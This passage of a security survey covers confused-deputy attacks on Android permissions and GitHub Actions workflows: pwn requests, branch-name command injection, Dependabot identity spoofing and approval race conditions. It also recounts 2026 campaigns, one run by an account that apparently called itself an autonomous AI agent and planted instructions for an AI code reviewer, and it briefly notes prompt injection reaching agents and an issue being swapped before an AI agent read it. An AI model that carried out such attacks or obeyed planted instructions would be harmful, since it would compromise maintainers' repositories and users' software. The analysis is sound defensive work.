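The table applies each mechanism's rules to four cases, assuming that no program overrides them or drops a caller.

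| What happens | Stack inspection | History-based control | IPC Inspection | Quire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted program acts on an untrusted request before replying | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A trusted program acts on a value that untrusted code returned | Allows | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
| Untrusted code returned a value, but the trusted program ignores it | Allows | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
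| A trusted program saves an untrusted request and acts on it after a restart | Allows | Allows | Allows | Refuses, if the program saved the list of callers too |

None of the four distinguishes a returned value that matters from one that the program ignores. Doing so requires tracking what influenced the action. Pistoia and colleagues proposed keeping the usual search of the stack and also labeling values and the program's path, much like the full provenance tracking in the previous section.

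Felt and colleagues considered a related technique for phones, taint tracking, which marks data from the requester and follows the marks through the deputy. Some apps act on a message without reading it, so the tracker would have to follow the program's branches as well as its data. Felt and colleagues rejected the technique because tracking that worked for every programming language made programs more than ten times slower, and they expected the system to refuse too much.

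Tracking data does have an advantage when the deputy already has the data the requester wants. If the mapping app has stored the phone's location, it can give the malicious app the stored copy without calling the location service again. Neither Quire nor IPC Inspection would stop this, because no protected operation takes place. Of the 142 protected Android functions that Felt and colleagues classified, 58 returned data and 84 performed actions.

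### What the intersection rule costs

Taking permissions away from a running app can disrupt what the user is doing. IPC Inspection therefore starts a separate instance of the app to handle any message that would reduce its permissions, while the instance on the user's screen keeps its permissions. Extra instances use memory and battery, though Felt and colleagues expected that a phone would usually need only one at a time.

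Some apps cannot run as two instances at once. Android's Music app, for example, had a background service that managed the current playlist, so two instances would have conflicted. Such an app can request to run as a single instance, but then every message from a less privileged app removes more of its permissions until it exits. A hostile app could disable it by sending messages. To prevent this, the developer has to list which senders the app will accept, so in these cases the defence still depends on developers' diligence.

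The rule can also lead apps to ask for permissions they would not otherwise need, which Felt and colleagues call permission bloat. An app that acquires a permission for this reason can also use it directly, so the rule can spread the authority it was meant to limit. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, identified beers with a separate barcode scanner, which had the camera permission that Beer Cloud lacked. Under IPC Inspection, Beer Cloud would need that permission too, although the scanner already asked the user before doing anything privileged. Blackmoon File Browser would need internet access to share files through Gmail. ScrobbleDroid, which posted the songs a user had played to a website, would need four more permissions to connect to Music, though the service it used did not need all four.

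Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user for temporary approval when an app needs a permission that the requester lacks. This would be easier to add to web browsers, which already asked about permissions at the moment of use. The researchers did not build the prompt for Android and noted that someone would have to test whether users understood it.

A survey of 20 randomly selected apps estimated how many developers would have to change their apps to work with IPC Inspection. It involved using the apps, logging their messages and reading their declared permissions. Eleven either offered functions to other apps on purpose or used other apps' functions, so their developers might need to make minor changes. Four exposed functions by accident, and IPC Inspection would protect those functions without any work by their developers. One of the four would update itself from any file another app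 specified. The survey was small, and it predicted which apps would need changes but didn't measure how many would break.

### Replies and stored requests

IPC Inspection does not reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply to its own request. Without this exception, Beer Cloud would stop working. After it gets a barcode from the scanner app, it sends the beer's name and the user's location to its server. The scanner has no location permission, so if its reply reduced Beer Cloud's permissions, Beer Cloud could no longer send the location. In many pairs of Android apps, each app has some permission that the other lacks.

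The exception allows attacks like Fournet and Gordon's file-name example. Felt and colleagues said that such attacks were uncommon among phone apps in 2011, but did not count them. When an AI agent fetches a web page containing a prompt injection, it receives the attacker's text as a reply, so under this rule it would keep all its permissions.

A deputy can also save a request and carry it out later, once it has its full permissions back. Felt and colleagues discuss this mainly as something a malicious deputy might do. They did not try to prevent that, because a malicious app could misuse its permissions anyway. They expected ordinary apps to delay requests rarely, but build jobs routinely leave files that later jobs use. Quire can handle a delayed request, but only if the developer writes the app to save the list of callers with the request and send both on together.

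### Vulnerable interfaces in later versions of Android

Android's system services also act as deputies for apps and for each other. Gorski searched the services in Android 8.1 for permission re-delegation in *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform* (NC State, 2019). When an app calls a service and that service calls another in a separate process, the second service can identify only the first as its caller, so the first must check that the app is entitled to the result.

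Let *A*(*e*) be the set of permissions that a service function *e* requires of its caller. If *e*₁ calls *e*₂, no re-delegation occurs as long as

*A*(*e*₁) ⊇ *A*(*e*₂).

If each function in a chain requires everything that the next one does, the first requires everything that the last one does. This condition is similar to the intersection rule, under which permissions cannot grow along the chain, but here the requirements must not grow. Gorski's tool found 15,483 paths that broke the condition. Every longer path that breaks it contains a neighbouring pair that does too, so Gorski could narrow the search by starting with the pairs. Further filtering left 490 paths for a person to inspect.

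Gorski judged 170 of them vulnerable. They started from 86 different functions, of which 14 had missing checks unrelated to re-delegation. Fifty-five of the other 72 let an app keep the phone awake without the required permission, which mostly risks draining the battery. Some of the rest were more serious. One let any app join a list reserved for apps that the user or the system had approved, which gave it network access and let it keep the device awake. Two others let any app prevent the user from unlocking the phone.

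These results came from reading code. Gorski had not built working attacks and was still discussing the findings with Google. The results cover system services, whereas Felt and colleagues attacked apps, so the two counts do not show whether the problem grew between 2011 and 2019. Some of the 320 paths that Gorski judged harmless were false alarms from the tool, but in five, the first function required fewer permissions because it returned only part of the protected data. A strict intersection rule would also block these legitimate services.

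A separate search of Android 9 found 12 functions that gave apps improper access to protected files, including one that let any app write to the system's logs. *FRED*, by Gorski, Thorn and colleagues, describes the services involved as confused deputies because they have access to files that apps do not.

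## Build workflows that outsiders can set off

When a stranger's pull request starts a job, GitHub normally reduces the job's permissions, much as IPC Inspection reduces an Android app's. GitHub also offers another trigger that leaves the permissions in place. A project that uses this trigger carelessly lets strangers run code with the project's credentials, and during 2026 several attackers ran automated searches for such projects.

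### Two triggers for the same event

The triggers pull_request and pull_request_target respond to the same events, such as someone opening a pull request, but GitHub runs a different version of the workflow file for each. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that under pull_request, the file comes from the pull request's merge commit, a trial combination of the proposed changes and the existing code. If the pull request comes from a fork, an outsider controls that commit and can rewrite the job. Under pull_request_target, the file comes from the project's default branch, which outsiders cannot change. GitHub sets the job's rights based on this difference.

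| For a pull request from a fork | pull_request | pull_request_target |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The pull request | The default branch |
| Code the job fetches unless told otherwise | The pull request | The default branch |
| Job token | Read-only | The project's normal token, which may allow writing |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

The pull_request rules come close to the intersection rule. Anyone can read a public repository, so a read-only token adds little to what the stranger already had. But GitHub applies the same restrictions to every pull request from a fork, without working out which permissions the author and the job have in common. It can also hold these jobs until a maintainer approves them, to keep strangers from abusing the machines that run them.

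The second trigger exists because a read-only job cannot do some routine work. Suppose a project wants each new pull request to have a label for the part of the code it changes. A job limited to a stranger's rights cannot apply one, but a pull_request_target job can. It runs the maintainers' labelling code, which picks a label based on the names of the changed files. As in Rajani and colleagues' branch example, the contributor influences only which of the maintainers' own outcomes occurs. GitHub lists labelling, triage and posting authenticated status checks among the trigger's intended uses.

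Other jobs need both the outsider's code and the project's credentials. Some projects' tests download components from a private registry that requires a password, and maintainers want to run those tests on outsiders' changes. A pull_request job does not have the password, so developers often switch to pull_request_target and have the job fetch the contributor's code instead of their own.

### When the job runs the outsider's code

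Security researchers call the resulting attack a "pwn request", from hackers' slang for taking control of a system. GitHub Security Lab warned that it can let whoever opens a pull request write to the repository or obtain its secrets. Datadog Security Labs divided the attack into steps, and the table adds the authority available at each one.

| Step | Whose instructions the computer follows | Authority available |
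|---|---|---|
| The outsider edits build files in a fork | The outsider's | Full control of the fork, none over the project |
| The outsider opens a pull request | The outsider's | Permission to propose a change |
| GitHub starts the job | The maintainers' | The job token and the project's secrets |
| The job fetches the fork's code | The maintainers' | The same, with the outsider's files now on the same machine |
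| The job builds or tests that code | The outsider's | Everything the job can do |

The outsider gains the job's authority when the job runs the code, and fetching it does no harm by itself. Maintainers can easily overlook how many ordinary operations run code. A test command runs whatever the outsider's test files contain. Building a project or installing its dependencies can run scripts named in its configuration files, which the outsider can also edit. Hardy's compiler performed only its own operations on a file that the user named, whereas a job that runs an outsider's tests lets the outsider choose the operations as well.

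How much an outsider gains depends on which credentials the job holds. *pull_request_target Exploitation*, from the software company JFrog, describes a test of a workflow belonging to Typst, a typesetting system. The workflow ran test code from pull requests in a job that held a credential for changing packages on Typst's download network. The job also held the private key of a GitHub App, which could create tokens valid across the Typst organization. Someone with permission only to propose a change could therefore have modified the organization's repositories and the packages that users download. JFrog demonstrated that it could steal a token and write to a repository.

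A job's authority also includes whatever its machine can reach. Some projects run jobs on their own computers, and GitHub advises them to cut those machines off from internal systems and not to reuse them across runs. Otherwise, a stranger's code could reach a company's internal network even if the job had no secrets.

Pwn requests most often exploit pull_request_target, but any job that has secrets is exposed if it fetches and runs a stranger's code. That includes jobs that start when somebody posts a comment or when another workflow finishes.

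### When the job pastes the outsider's text into a command

An outsider can also use a job's authority without the job fetching any of their code. Workflow files often contain short scripts with placeholders for details of the event, such as the title of a pull request. GitHub fills in the placeholders before passing the script to the shell, the program that runs it. The shell cannot distinguish the outsider's text from the maintainer's, so if the outsider's text has the form of a command, the shell runs it with the job's credentials available.

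Outsiders control much of this text. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, mentions titles, comments, branch names and file paths. A maintainer who reads only the proposed changes may see nothing wrong. In an attack on a Microsoft repository in early 2026, the attacker proposed a one-character change and put the command in the branch name.

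Tenki, a cloud company, describes weaknesses in two widely used projects that could give an attacker very different amounts of authority. In Cloudflare's Workers SDK, an attacker could use a crafted branch name to run commands on Cloudflare's build machines, but could not reach production secrets. In Black, a Python code formatter with 130 million installs a month, anyone could use a pull request to run code and steal an automation token. With that token, an attacker could approve pull requests as the project's own bot, which opened a path to the main branch.

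To prevent this kind of injection, maintainers can store the outsider's text in an environment variable, a named value that a script can look up while it runs. The script then contains only the name, and the shell treats the text as data. Robinson recommends both this and validating the text before use. The advisory also recommends running workflows only on contributions from trusted collaborators, though that would rule out some of the jobs for which projects adopted pull_request_target.

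### hackerbot-claw

In February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public repositories in both of these ways. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) writes in *hackerbot-claw*, StepSecurity's report on the campaign, that the account worked from an index of vulnerable patterns with 9 classes and 47 sub-patterns. Between February 21 and March 2, according to Sharma, it targeted at least seven repositories and opened more than 12 pull requests.

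| Target | What started the job | What the attacker supplied | Outcome, according to Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of software in the Go language | A pull request | Code in a quality-check script | Code ran, and the attacker stole a job token with write permission |
| Akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project | A comment | Code in a version script | Code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A comment | A branch name | Code probably ran |
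| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | A comment | File names | Code probably ran |
| ambient-code/platform | A pull request | Instructions to an AI reviewer | The AI model refused |
| Trivy, the security scanner | A pull request | Code in a setup step | Code ran, and the attacker stole an access token and took over the repository |
| RustPython, a Python interpreter | A pull request | A branch name | The shell ran part of the command, which then failed |

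Sharma reports code execution in at least four of these seven targets in the opening and at least six in a later passage, but counts five as compromised in the summary. The totals probably differ because Sharma updated the report and used different standards of success. Awesome-go, Akri, Microsoft and Datadog make four. Trivy, whose details Sharma added in an update, makes five, and RustPython makes six if a partly executed command counts. Only the attempt on ambient-code's AI reviewer failed completely.

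Other reports do not clear this up. Datadog Security Labs says that the campaign achieved code execution in more than half of its targets, which fits all three of Sharma's totals. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* (2026) mentions seven successful attacks, which would have to include the one that the AI reviewer refused. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* (2026) lists an eighth target, Datadog's datadog-agent, but does not give the outcome. It also gives a narrower period for the campaign, February 27 to 28, which excludes the attack on RustPython if Sharma's date of March 2 is right.

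The evidence that the attacker's code ran at Microsoft and Datadog is indirect. Sharma infers that it ran at Microsoft because a step that should have taken milliseconds took 2 minutes and 38 seconds. The Datadog job had a similar unexplained gap, but Datadog Security Labs says the company's controls stopped the attack. Both accounts could be true if the code ran but could not reach anything valuable.

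Running code on a temporary build machine may gain an attacker very little, so the number of stolen credentials is a better measure of the damage. Sharma reports thefts at only two targets, awesome-go and Trivy. The awesome-go token could push commits and merge pull requests in one of GitHub's most popular repositories, though a quality check needs neither permission. The attacker opened six pull requests over 18 hours, and the first four failed. Sharma reports that the awesome-go repository remained intact. From Trivy, the attacker stole a personal access token. Unlike a job token, it remains valid after the job ends, and the attacker used it 19 minutes after the job ran.

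The three jobs that started on comments did not check who had written the comment. At Akri, for example, a comment containing a certain phrase made the job update the project's version number. The maintainers presumably meant the phrase as a command for themselves, but any GitHub user could open a pull request with an altered script and then post the comment that made the job run it. GitHub had recorded the commenter's name and relationship to the project, but the workflow did not use that information.

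Datadog's developers fixed their workflows within nine hours of the attack. They restricted the comment command to the project's members and owners and moved outsiders' text into environment variables. They also made the job token read-only in eight workflow files, which reduces what an attacker can do if the other two measures fail.

The attacker may have practised beforehand. BoostSecurity Labs found that an account called MegaGame10418 had tried the same injection technique on a test repository owned by the software company New Relic on January 27. The account then attacked Trivy about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. A Trivy maintainer concluded from the project's audit logs that the two accounts probably belonged to the same attacker. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged Trivy's vulnerable workflow in November 2025, three months before the first known attack on it.

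### prt-scan

A second campaign, named prt-scan after the branches it created, relied on volume. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen publicly identified it on April 2, 2026, but Wiz, a cloud security company, traced it back to March 11. The attacker searched for repositories that used pull_request_target, forked them, and added malicious code to a file each project's build was likely to run. The attacker then opened a pull request from each fork with a bland title about build configuration.

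Wiz attributes six waves of pull requests, each from a different account, to the same attacker. The first account opened 10 and the second 47. The last opened more than 475 in 26 hours, bringing the total to well over 500. SafeDep's *prt-scan* (2026) independently found more than 219 pull requests with the same description and branch pattern. Its count is lower probably because it was made before the last wave ended.

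This speed and the way later pull requests adapted the malicious code to each project's programming language led Wiz to believe that the attacker used AI. The adaptation was unreliable, and some pull requests put a Rust build file into Python projects.

Fewer than 10% of the more than 450 attempts that Wiz analysed succeeded. Most of the successful ones were against small hobby projects and exposed only temporary GitHub credentials. Some losses were more serious. Wiz verified thefts of credentials for the cloud services AWS, Cloudflare and Netlify, and the attacker also compromised at least two packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, affecting 106 versions. The two packages shared a maintainer.

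Larger projects, including Sentry, OpenSearch and NixOS, blocked the attack. Wiz credits requiring approval for first-time contributors, restricting which accounts could start a workflow, and starting workflows only when certain files had changed. The first two check who opened the pull request, which the labelling bot's project did not do. The third checks only what the pull request changes, so an attacker who picked a different file might have got past it.

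Limited job tokens also protected projects where the malicious code did run. The code tried to add a workflow to the project's default branch to collect every secret that the other workflows used. It also tried to apply labels such as "safe to test", which some projects use to mark a pull request as approved for a privileged job. Both steps require write permission, which the stolen tokens usually lacked. Wiz takes the attempts as a sign that the attacker did not understand GitHub's permissions.

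In one case, the attacker's code at first found only the job token. It kept running in the background, and minutes later a test step loaded a secret AWS key, which the code copied into a comment on the pull request. The code did not capture the key's identifier. Giving a secret only to a late step in a job therefore does not protect it from code that an earlier step left running.

### Commands hidden in issues and comments

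On October 29, 2026, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware reported another campaign, in which coordinated attempts were made to inject commands into public repositories' build jobs through issues, pull requests and comments. They found attempts to extract data from build systems and evidence that some commands had run. *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI*, a blog post by rulestack, reports 83 commands aimed at 61 repositories. These figures count attempts, so they do not show how many projects were harmed.

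Filing an issue takes less effort than a pwn request, because the attacker needs no fork and changes no code. GitHub's restrictions on jobs that forks start cover only pull_request and two related triggers for reviews, so a job that starts on an issue or a comment has the project's normal token and access to its secrets. The elementary-data attack in April took just one comment. Trend Micro reports that the project's own release pipeline signed the malicious package, so users who checked the signature would have found it valid.

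A much larger campaign came to light in November 2026. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports findings by the security company Aikido that attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The pull requests only tested which repositories the accounts could modify. Where an account had write access, the attackers used it to add their code directly. At least 1,835 repositories ran the attackers' code and lost credentials. GitHub's limits on outsiders could not have stopped the attackers, because the compromised accounts already had the permissions they needed.

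### What GitHub changed

GitHub has changed which version of a workflow runs, what the standard tool for fetching code will accept, and whether public repositories can use pull_request_target by default.

In the first change, in November 2025, GitHub began running every pull_request_target job from the workflow file on the repository's default branch. Each branch can have its own copy of that file, and GitHub used to run the copy on the branch that the pull request proposed to change. Whoever opened the pull request chose that branch, so an outsider could pick an old one with an unsafe workflow, even if the maintainers had already fixed the main branch. Maintainers now have only one copy to fix. The change doesn't help a project whose default branch has an unsafe workflow, and the campaigns of 2026 found many such projects.

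The second change affects the checkout action, which most jobs use to fetch code. Version 7, which GitHub (2026) released in June, blocks pull_request_target jobs from fetching code from a fork's pull request, whether the workflow specifies the fork's repository or a particular commit in the pull request. It applies the same block to jobs that start after a workflow triggered by a pull request has finished. The job fails at the checkout step, before downloading the outsider's files. GitHub scheduled the same protection to reach all supported older major versions on July 16.

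Projects that refer to the action by a major version, such as "v4", receive the July update automatically, but those that specify an exact release or commit have to upgrade manually. Robinson's advisory recommends specifying exact commits for other people's actions, which guards against redirected version tags like Trivy's. Projects that follow this advice therefore don't get the new safeguard until they upgrade.

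Four of hackerbot-claw's seven targets (awesome-go, Trivy, ambient-code and RustPython) had a pull_request_target job that fetched the fork's code. The new checkout would have stopped those jobs if they used the standard checkout action. RustPython's malicious command was in the branch name, but the job would have failed before using that name. The jobs at Akri, Microsoft and Datadog started on comments, which the change does not cover. Akri's job fetched and ran an outsider's code just as awesome-go's did, and the new checkout would have allowed it.

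The new checkout also does not stop a script from fetching the same code with a different tool, or a job from fetching code from an unrelated repository. A job can still run files that an earlier, unprivileged job produced from a stranger's code. Even a job that never fetches the fork can paste an outsider's text into a command, which is why Tenki argues that version 7 would not have prevented the kind of weakness found at Cloudflare.

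Maintainers can opt out of the protection with a setting on the checkout step. GitHub put the word "unsafe" in the setting's name so that reviewers and scanning tools will notice it. A pull request's author cannot turn the setting on for a pull_request_target job, because the workflow file comes from the default branch. The opt-out, like endorsement as Rajani and colleagues define it, is only as sound as the judgment of the person who adds it. If another maintainer later adds a build step to the job, the setting will still be there and the outsider's code will run.

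GitHub's advice on when to opt out is not entirely consistent. It tells maintainers to opt out only after confirming that the job never executes the fetched code. Yet one of its examples of a legitimate use is a coverage report that needs a private registry. Such a report shows which parts of a program the tests exercise, and producing it normally requires running them. For complex workflows, GitHub also suggests handling outsiders' code separately from secrets. An unprivileged job can run the tests, and a privileged one can then publish the results. This works only if the second job treats everything from the first as untrusted data.

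GitHub's third change was a default policy that blocks pull_request_target in public repositories. At first, the policy only recorded which jobs it would have blocked, so that maintainers could prepare. GitHub set enforcement for December 2, 2026. A project that still needs the trigger can adopt a policy that explicitly allows it. The default does not replace a relevant policy that a project already has.

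Blocking the trigger protects maintainers who don't realize their workflow is dangerous, and it guards against both unsafe code and unsafe text. It also blocks harmless labelling jobs until somebody at the project allows them. Once a project allows the trigger for one job, its other pull_request_target jobs depend on the checkout protection and careful workflow design, unless the project's policy distinguishes between jobs.

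If hackerbot-claw's targets had used the policy, it would have blocked the same four pull_request_target jobs as the new checkout and missed the same three jobs triggered by comments. Projects with comment commands still have to check who wrote each comment, as Datadog's developers did after the attack.

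## Checks that trust a bot's name or an earlier approval

Checking who triggered a job protects a project only if the person checked is the one whose code the job will use. Many projects instead check which account acted last on a pull request, and a stranger can get a trusted bot to act last. Others wait for a maintainer's approval but then run the newest version of the code, which the contributor may have changed since the maintainer read it.

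### Why projects merge a bot's changes automatically

Most programs depend on packages that other people write and keep updating. Dependabot, a free GitHub app, looks for outdated dependencies in a repository. When it finds one, it creates a branch that uses the newer version and opens a pull request.

Python Security's *Vulnerability in GitHub Actions workflow for PyPI* describes how Dependabot burdened the maintainers of PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, with many separate pull requests because it could not group its updates. The maintainers adopted a workflow to group them. In 2021, a researcher reported a flaw in the workflow that could have given an attacker write permission to PyPI's source code.

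Other teams let a workflow merge Dependabot's pull requests without anyone reading them. This is reasonable to want, since Dependabot normally changes little more than version numbers and the project's tests can catch an update that breaks something. GitHub publishes example workflows for approving and merging these pull requests. The job needs write permission to merge, so the project restricts it to run only when the acting account is Dependabot's.

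An older version of GitHub's documentation used that condition in its example of automatic approval. The example ran on the `pull_request` event, so a stranger who passed the check from a fork would still have had a read-only token. Some projects put the same condition in `pull_request_target` jobs, where it was the only check preventing strangers from using the project's permissions.

### Who acted last

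GitHub records several identities for a pull request. The actor is the account that caused the latest event, such as opening the pull request or adding a commit to it. The author is the account that opened the pull request. Each commit also carries a name and an email address, and whoever makes the commit can set both to anything. On an ordinary Dependabot pull request, all of these identify Dependabot, so a developer who checks the wrong one will not notice the mistake.

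Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, published by the security company Synacktiv, showed how a stranger can make the actor and the author differ.

| Step | Last actor on the project's pull request | Does the check pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger forks the project, adds a change to the fork's main branch and turns on Dependabot there | No pull request yet | Not run |
| Dependabot creates an update branch in the fork, which includes the stranger's change because it starts from the fork's main branch | No pull request yet | Not run |
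| The stranger opens a pull request from that branch to the project | The stranger | No |
| The stranger, who owns the fork, asks Dependabot to rebuild the branch | The stranger | Not run again |
| Dependabot rebuilds the branch, which also updates the pull request in the project | Dependabot | Yes |

The newest commit now really is Dependabot's, but the stranger's change is still in the history beneath it.

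BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* calls Dependabot the confused deputy in this attack, but the term better fits the project's own job, which uses its authority to merge a stranger's pull request. Dependabot changes only a branch in the stranger's fork, which the stranger is entitled to request, and its only contribution to the attack is the name that the job trusts. GitHub still lists the stranger as the pull request's author, so the job could have checked who opened it.

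Vincent found the weakness in Spring Security, a security framework for Java programs, and in tRPC, a programming library. Both had jobs that merged pull requests when the check passed. Vincent tried the attack on a copy of Spring Security's repository rather than the real one, and a test file reached the copy's main branch. Both projects have since fixed their workflows.

The technique did not work on some similar workflows. The package manager Homebrew checked the pull request's author, and Vincent knew of no way to make Dependabot open a pull request in a repository that the attacker does not control. Many other projects checked only the actor in their own workflow files, but they also used a standard component that reads Dependabot's pull requests and checks the author. Searching only for the actor check would therefore overstate how many projects are vulnerable.

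BoostSecurity extended the technique to command injection. BoostSecurity and participants in a hacking event found two ways to make Dependabot update a branch whose name the attacker had chosen, so the name could hide a command. Dependabot's own branch names follow a fixed pattern, which had seemed to rule out such attacks. One method relied on a comment that told Dependabot to merge its own pull request, a feature GitHub removed on January 27, 2026. According to BoostSecurity, the other method still works, and attackers could use other public GitHub apps in similar ways.

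The merge comment also allowed an attack that did use Dependabot's own authority. Some projects exempt Dependabot from the rules that protect their main branch so that its updates can merge automatically. Someone with write access to the repository but not to the main branch could add code to Dependabot's branch and then tell Dependabot to merge it. Like Hardy's compiler, Dependabot would have used a special permission for someone who lacked it.

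### A forged name in 2022

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-29220 Detail* describes an earlier flaw involving the names on commits. Before version 3.2.0, an action that approved and merged Dependabot's pull requests checked that the actor was Dependabot but did not check that Dependabot's commits had a valid cryptographic signature.

The attacker in this case would have been the owner of another action that the project already used. If that action had enough permission, it could add a second commit to a genuine Dependabot pull request under Dependabot's name and email address. The merging action would accept both commits. Maintainers probably could not have traced the second commit to its source later, because its record would show only Dependabot's name.

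NVD describes the attack as theoretical, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-29220* (2022) includes an April 2025 assessment that lists no exploitation. Attackers did put Dependabot's name on malicious commits in July 2023. Checkmarx, a security company, found that they had used stolen personal access tokens, and ITPro's *Hackers are spoofing themselves as GitHub's Dependabot to steal user passwords* reports that they targeted hundreds of repositories. The tokens already gave the attackers write access, and the false name only made the commits look routine to people, so this was credential theft rather than authority laundering.

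### The attack on Kong

The software company Kong suffered a real attack of the kind Vincent had described. Its Ingress Controller is an open-source program that directs incoming traffic to applications on a cluster of machines. On August 28, 2024, three weeks after Vincent's article appeared, Kong switched one of the project's workflows from pull_request to pull_request_target so that approved contributors and Dependabot could run tests that needed secrets. It added permission checks that included Dependabot in the list of trusted accounts.

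An anonymous researcher warned Kong about the weakness on November 25. Kong replaced all the repository's secrets and reverted the workflow on the main branch and every branch in active development. It missed some old, unused branches, and outsiders could still trigger the unsafe workflow files on them at the time.

On December 23, an attacker opened a pull request against one of those branches and obtained a personal access token that the project's automated jobs used. About 22 hours later, the attacker used the token to start workflows on a branch that Kong had fixed, and soon afterwards published a version of the Ingress Controller that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The attacker also deleted workflow logs. Kong concluded that the malicious version probably came through one of its own build jobs rather than through a stolen password for Docker Hub, the registry where it appeared.

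Four users reported unusually high processor use on December 29. Kong confirmed the cause on January 2, 2025, and removed the image, which users had downloaded 202 times. An outside forensics firm found nothing malicious in it except the mining program.

Replacing the secrets in November did not protect Kong, because the attacker got the new ones through the old workflow. Kong later set workflow permissions to read-only across its public repositories and began separating the jobs that build software from those that publish it. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that pull_request_target workflows would run from the default branch's workflow file starting December 8, 2025. This change would have blocked the first step of the attack, since Kong had already fixed the workflow on its default branch.

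### From Release Drafter to a Google repository

*Release-Drafter To google/accompanist Compromise* (2024) demonstrated how far a stranger's authority could spread beyond the project with the faulty check. Release Drafter is an action that thousands of repositories use to prepare release notes. A job in its repository ran code from pull requests whenever Dependabot was the last actor, so anyone with a GitHub account could have used Vincent's technique to get a token that could write to the repository.

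With that token, an attacker could have pointed Release Drafter's version 5 tag to malicious code. Google's accompanist repository fetched the action by that tag whenever someone added code to its main branch, in a job whose token had full write access. Someone with no role in either project could therefore have changed Google's code without submitting anything to Google. A cryptocurrency wallet library's workflow used the same tag and also held a credential for publishing packages to npm.

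The researcher built copies of both repositories and carried out the whole attack on them. Google awarded $7,500 for the report and quickly protected its own repository. Release Drafter's maintainers fixed their repository on November 1, after a reminder. Google could not repair the faulty check, but it could limit the harm by pinning the action to an exact commit and reducing the job's permissions.

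De la Brosse (2026), in *First Week, First Hack*, found the faulty check still in use that year in @img/colour, a JavaScript package with more than 40 million downloads a week. De la Brosse used Vincent's technique to obtain a token with write access, then reported the problem to the maintainer. The maintainer fixed it within two days by switching the workflow to `pull_request`.

GitHub's checkout protection, released two months later, would stop the jobs at @img/colour and Spring Security because it blocks a fork's code regardless of which account acted last. It does not help where a job merges a pull request without fetching it. GitHub can merge the pull request on its own servers, so the stranger's code enters the project without passing through the checkout step.

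### Approvals of code that has since changed

Even when a maintainer must approve each contribution, the approval applies only to the code the maintainer has read. If the contributor changes the code after the approval and before the job fetches it, the job runs unreviewed code. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. GitHub Security Lab points out that checking who started the job does not help, because a real maintainer did start it.

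Dependabot's own repository, dependabot-core, had this problem until January 2025. Before merging an outsider's contribution, a maintainer would approve the pull request and then start a job that built it for testing. The job first confirmed the approval. GitHub cancelled approvals whenever a contributor changed the code, so the approved version was also the newest at that moment. A later part of the job then fetched whatever version was newest by then. In one run in December 2024, about 19 seconds passed between the two steps.

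If a contributor added a commit during those seconds, it could have been built by a job with permission to publish signed container images. These images package the software that carries out Dependabot's updates. The containers receive a copy of each repository they work on, so a malicious image could have sent private source code to the attacker. One build had about 35,000 downloads. The researcher who found the flaw worked it out from the workflow and its public logs. Two days after receiving the report, GitHub fixed the flaw by making the job record the approved commit and stop if it has fetched a different one.

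BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes a similar flaw at NVIDIA, where a bot copied an outsider's code into a branch of the main repository after a maintainer commented that it was fit to test. In a laboratory copy of this setup, BoostSecurity's script detected the comment and replaced the code before the bot copied it. The script could then restore the original code in the pull request, often before the reviewer's screen refreshed.

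The bot could also change workflow files, a permission GitHub never gives to a job token. An attacker could therefore have added a workflow that exposed all the repository's secrets. NVIDIA now requires the maintainer's comment to identify the exact commit.

A maintainer can also approve text that changes before an agent reads it. When a maintainer assigned an issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, the agent took about three seconds to read it. BoostSecurity found that the issue's author could use that time to replace a harmless request with a malicious one. GitHub has since fixed this.

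*Who's SHA is it Anyway* reports the same kind of flaw in Google Cloud Build, a separate build service that lets maintainers approve outsiders' builds by comment. Google has also mitigated this flaw. Researchers found all of these flaws, and an attacker would have needed a maintainer's cooperation and good timing to exploit any of them.

Comparing the time of a comment with the time of the last change is an unreliable fix. The developers of Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code, tried to make a job refuse any pull request that had changed after the maintainer's comment. Their script read the time of the last change from the wrong place, got no value and continued as though the check had passed. The researcher who had reported the original flaw reviewed this fix and missed the mistake. BoostSecurity found it in August 2025, after the flawed check had also spread to a Google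 repository.

BoostSecurity considers a time comparison possible but hard to get right. GitHub Security Lab advises against it because contributors can forge the dates on their commits and GitHub offers no reliable record of when a commit arrived. GitHub's own timestamps have also been wrong. Until July 2025, a maintainer could turn off a branch's protection, add a commit and turn the protection back on without changing GitHub's record of when the rule was last updated.

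### Comparing the repairs

| What the job checks | What a pass proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The last actor is the bot | The bot caused the latest event | Who opened the pull request and who wrote the code |
| The author is the bot | The bot opened the pull request | Who added commits later |
| The branch belongs to the project's own repository | Whoever changed the branch had write access | Whether someone misused that access |
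| The bot's signature on a commit is valid | The commit came from the bot | Who made the other commits |
| The commit matches the one approved | The code is the version that the reviewer approved | Whether the reviewer missed something |

Checking who opened the pull request stops Vincent's attack, because the stranger has to open it. *Audit Rules*, the documentation for the workflow security scanner zizmor, recommends this check, and GitHub's current examples use it. But it would not have stopped the attack on the 2022 action, in which Dependabot opened the pull request and someone else added to it.

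BoostSecurity's *Confused Deputy Auto-Merge* therefore suggests also refusing pull requests from forks. Dependabot normally opens its pull requests from a branch in the project's own repository, so its genuine updates would still pass. A stranger cannot write to that branch, though a compromised maintainer account or another job with write permission can.

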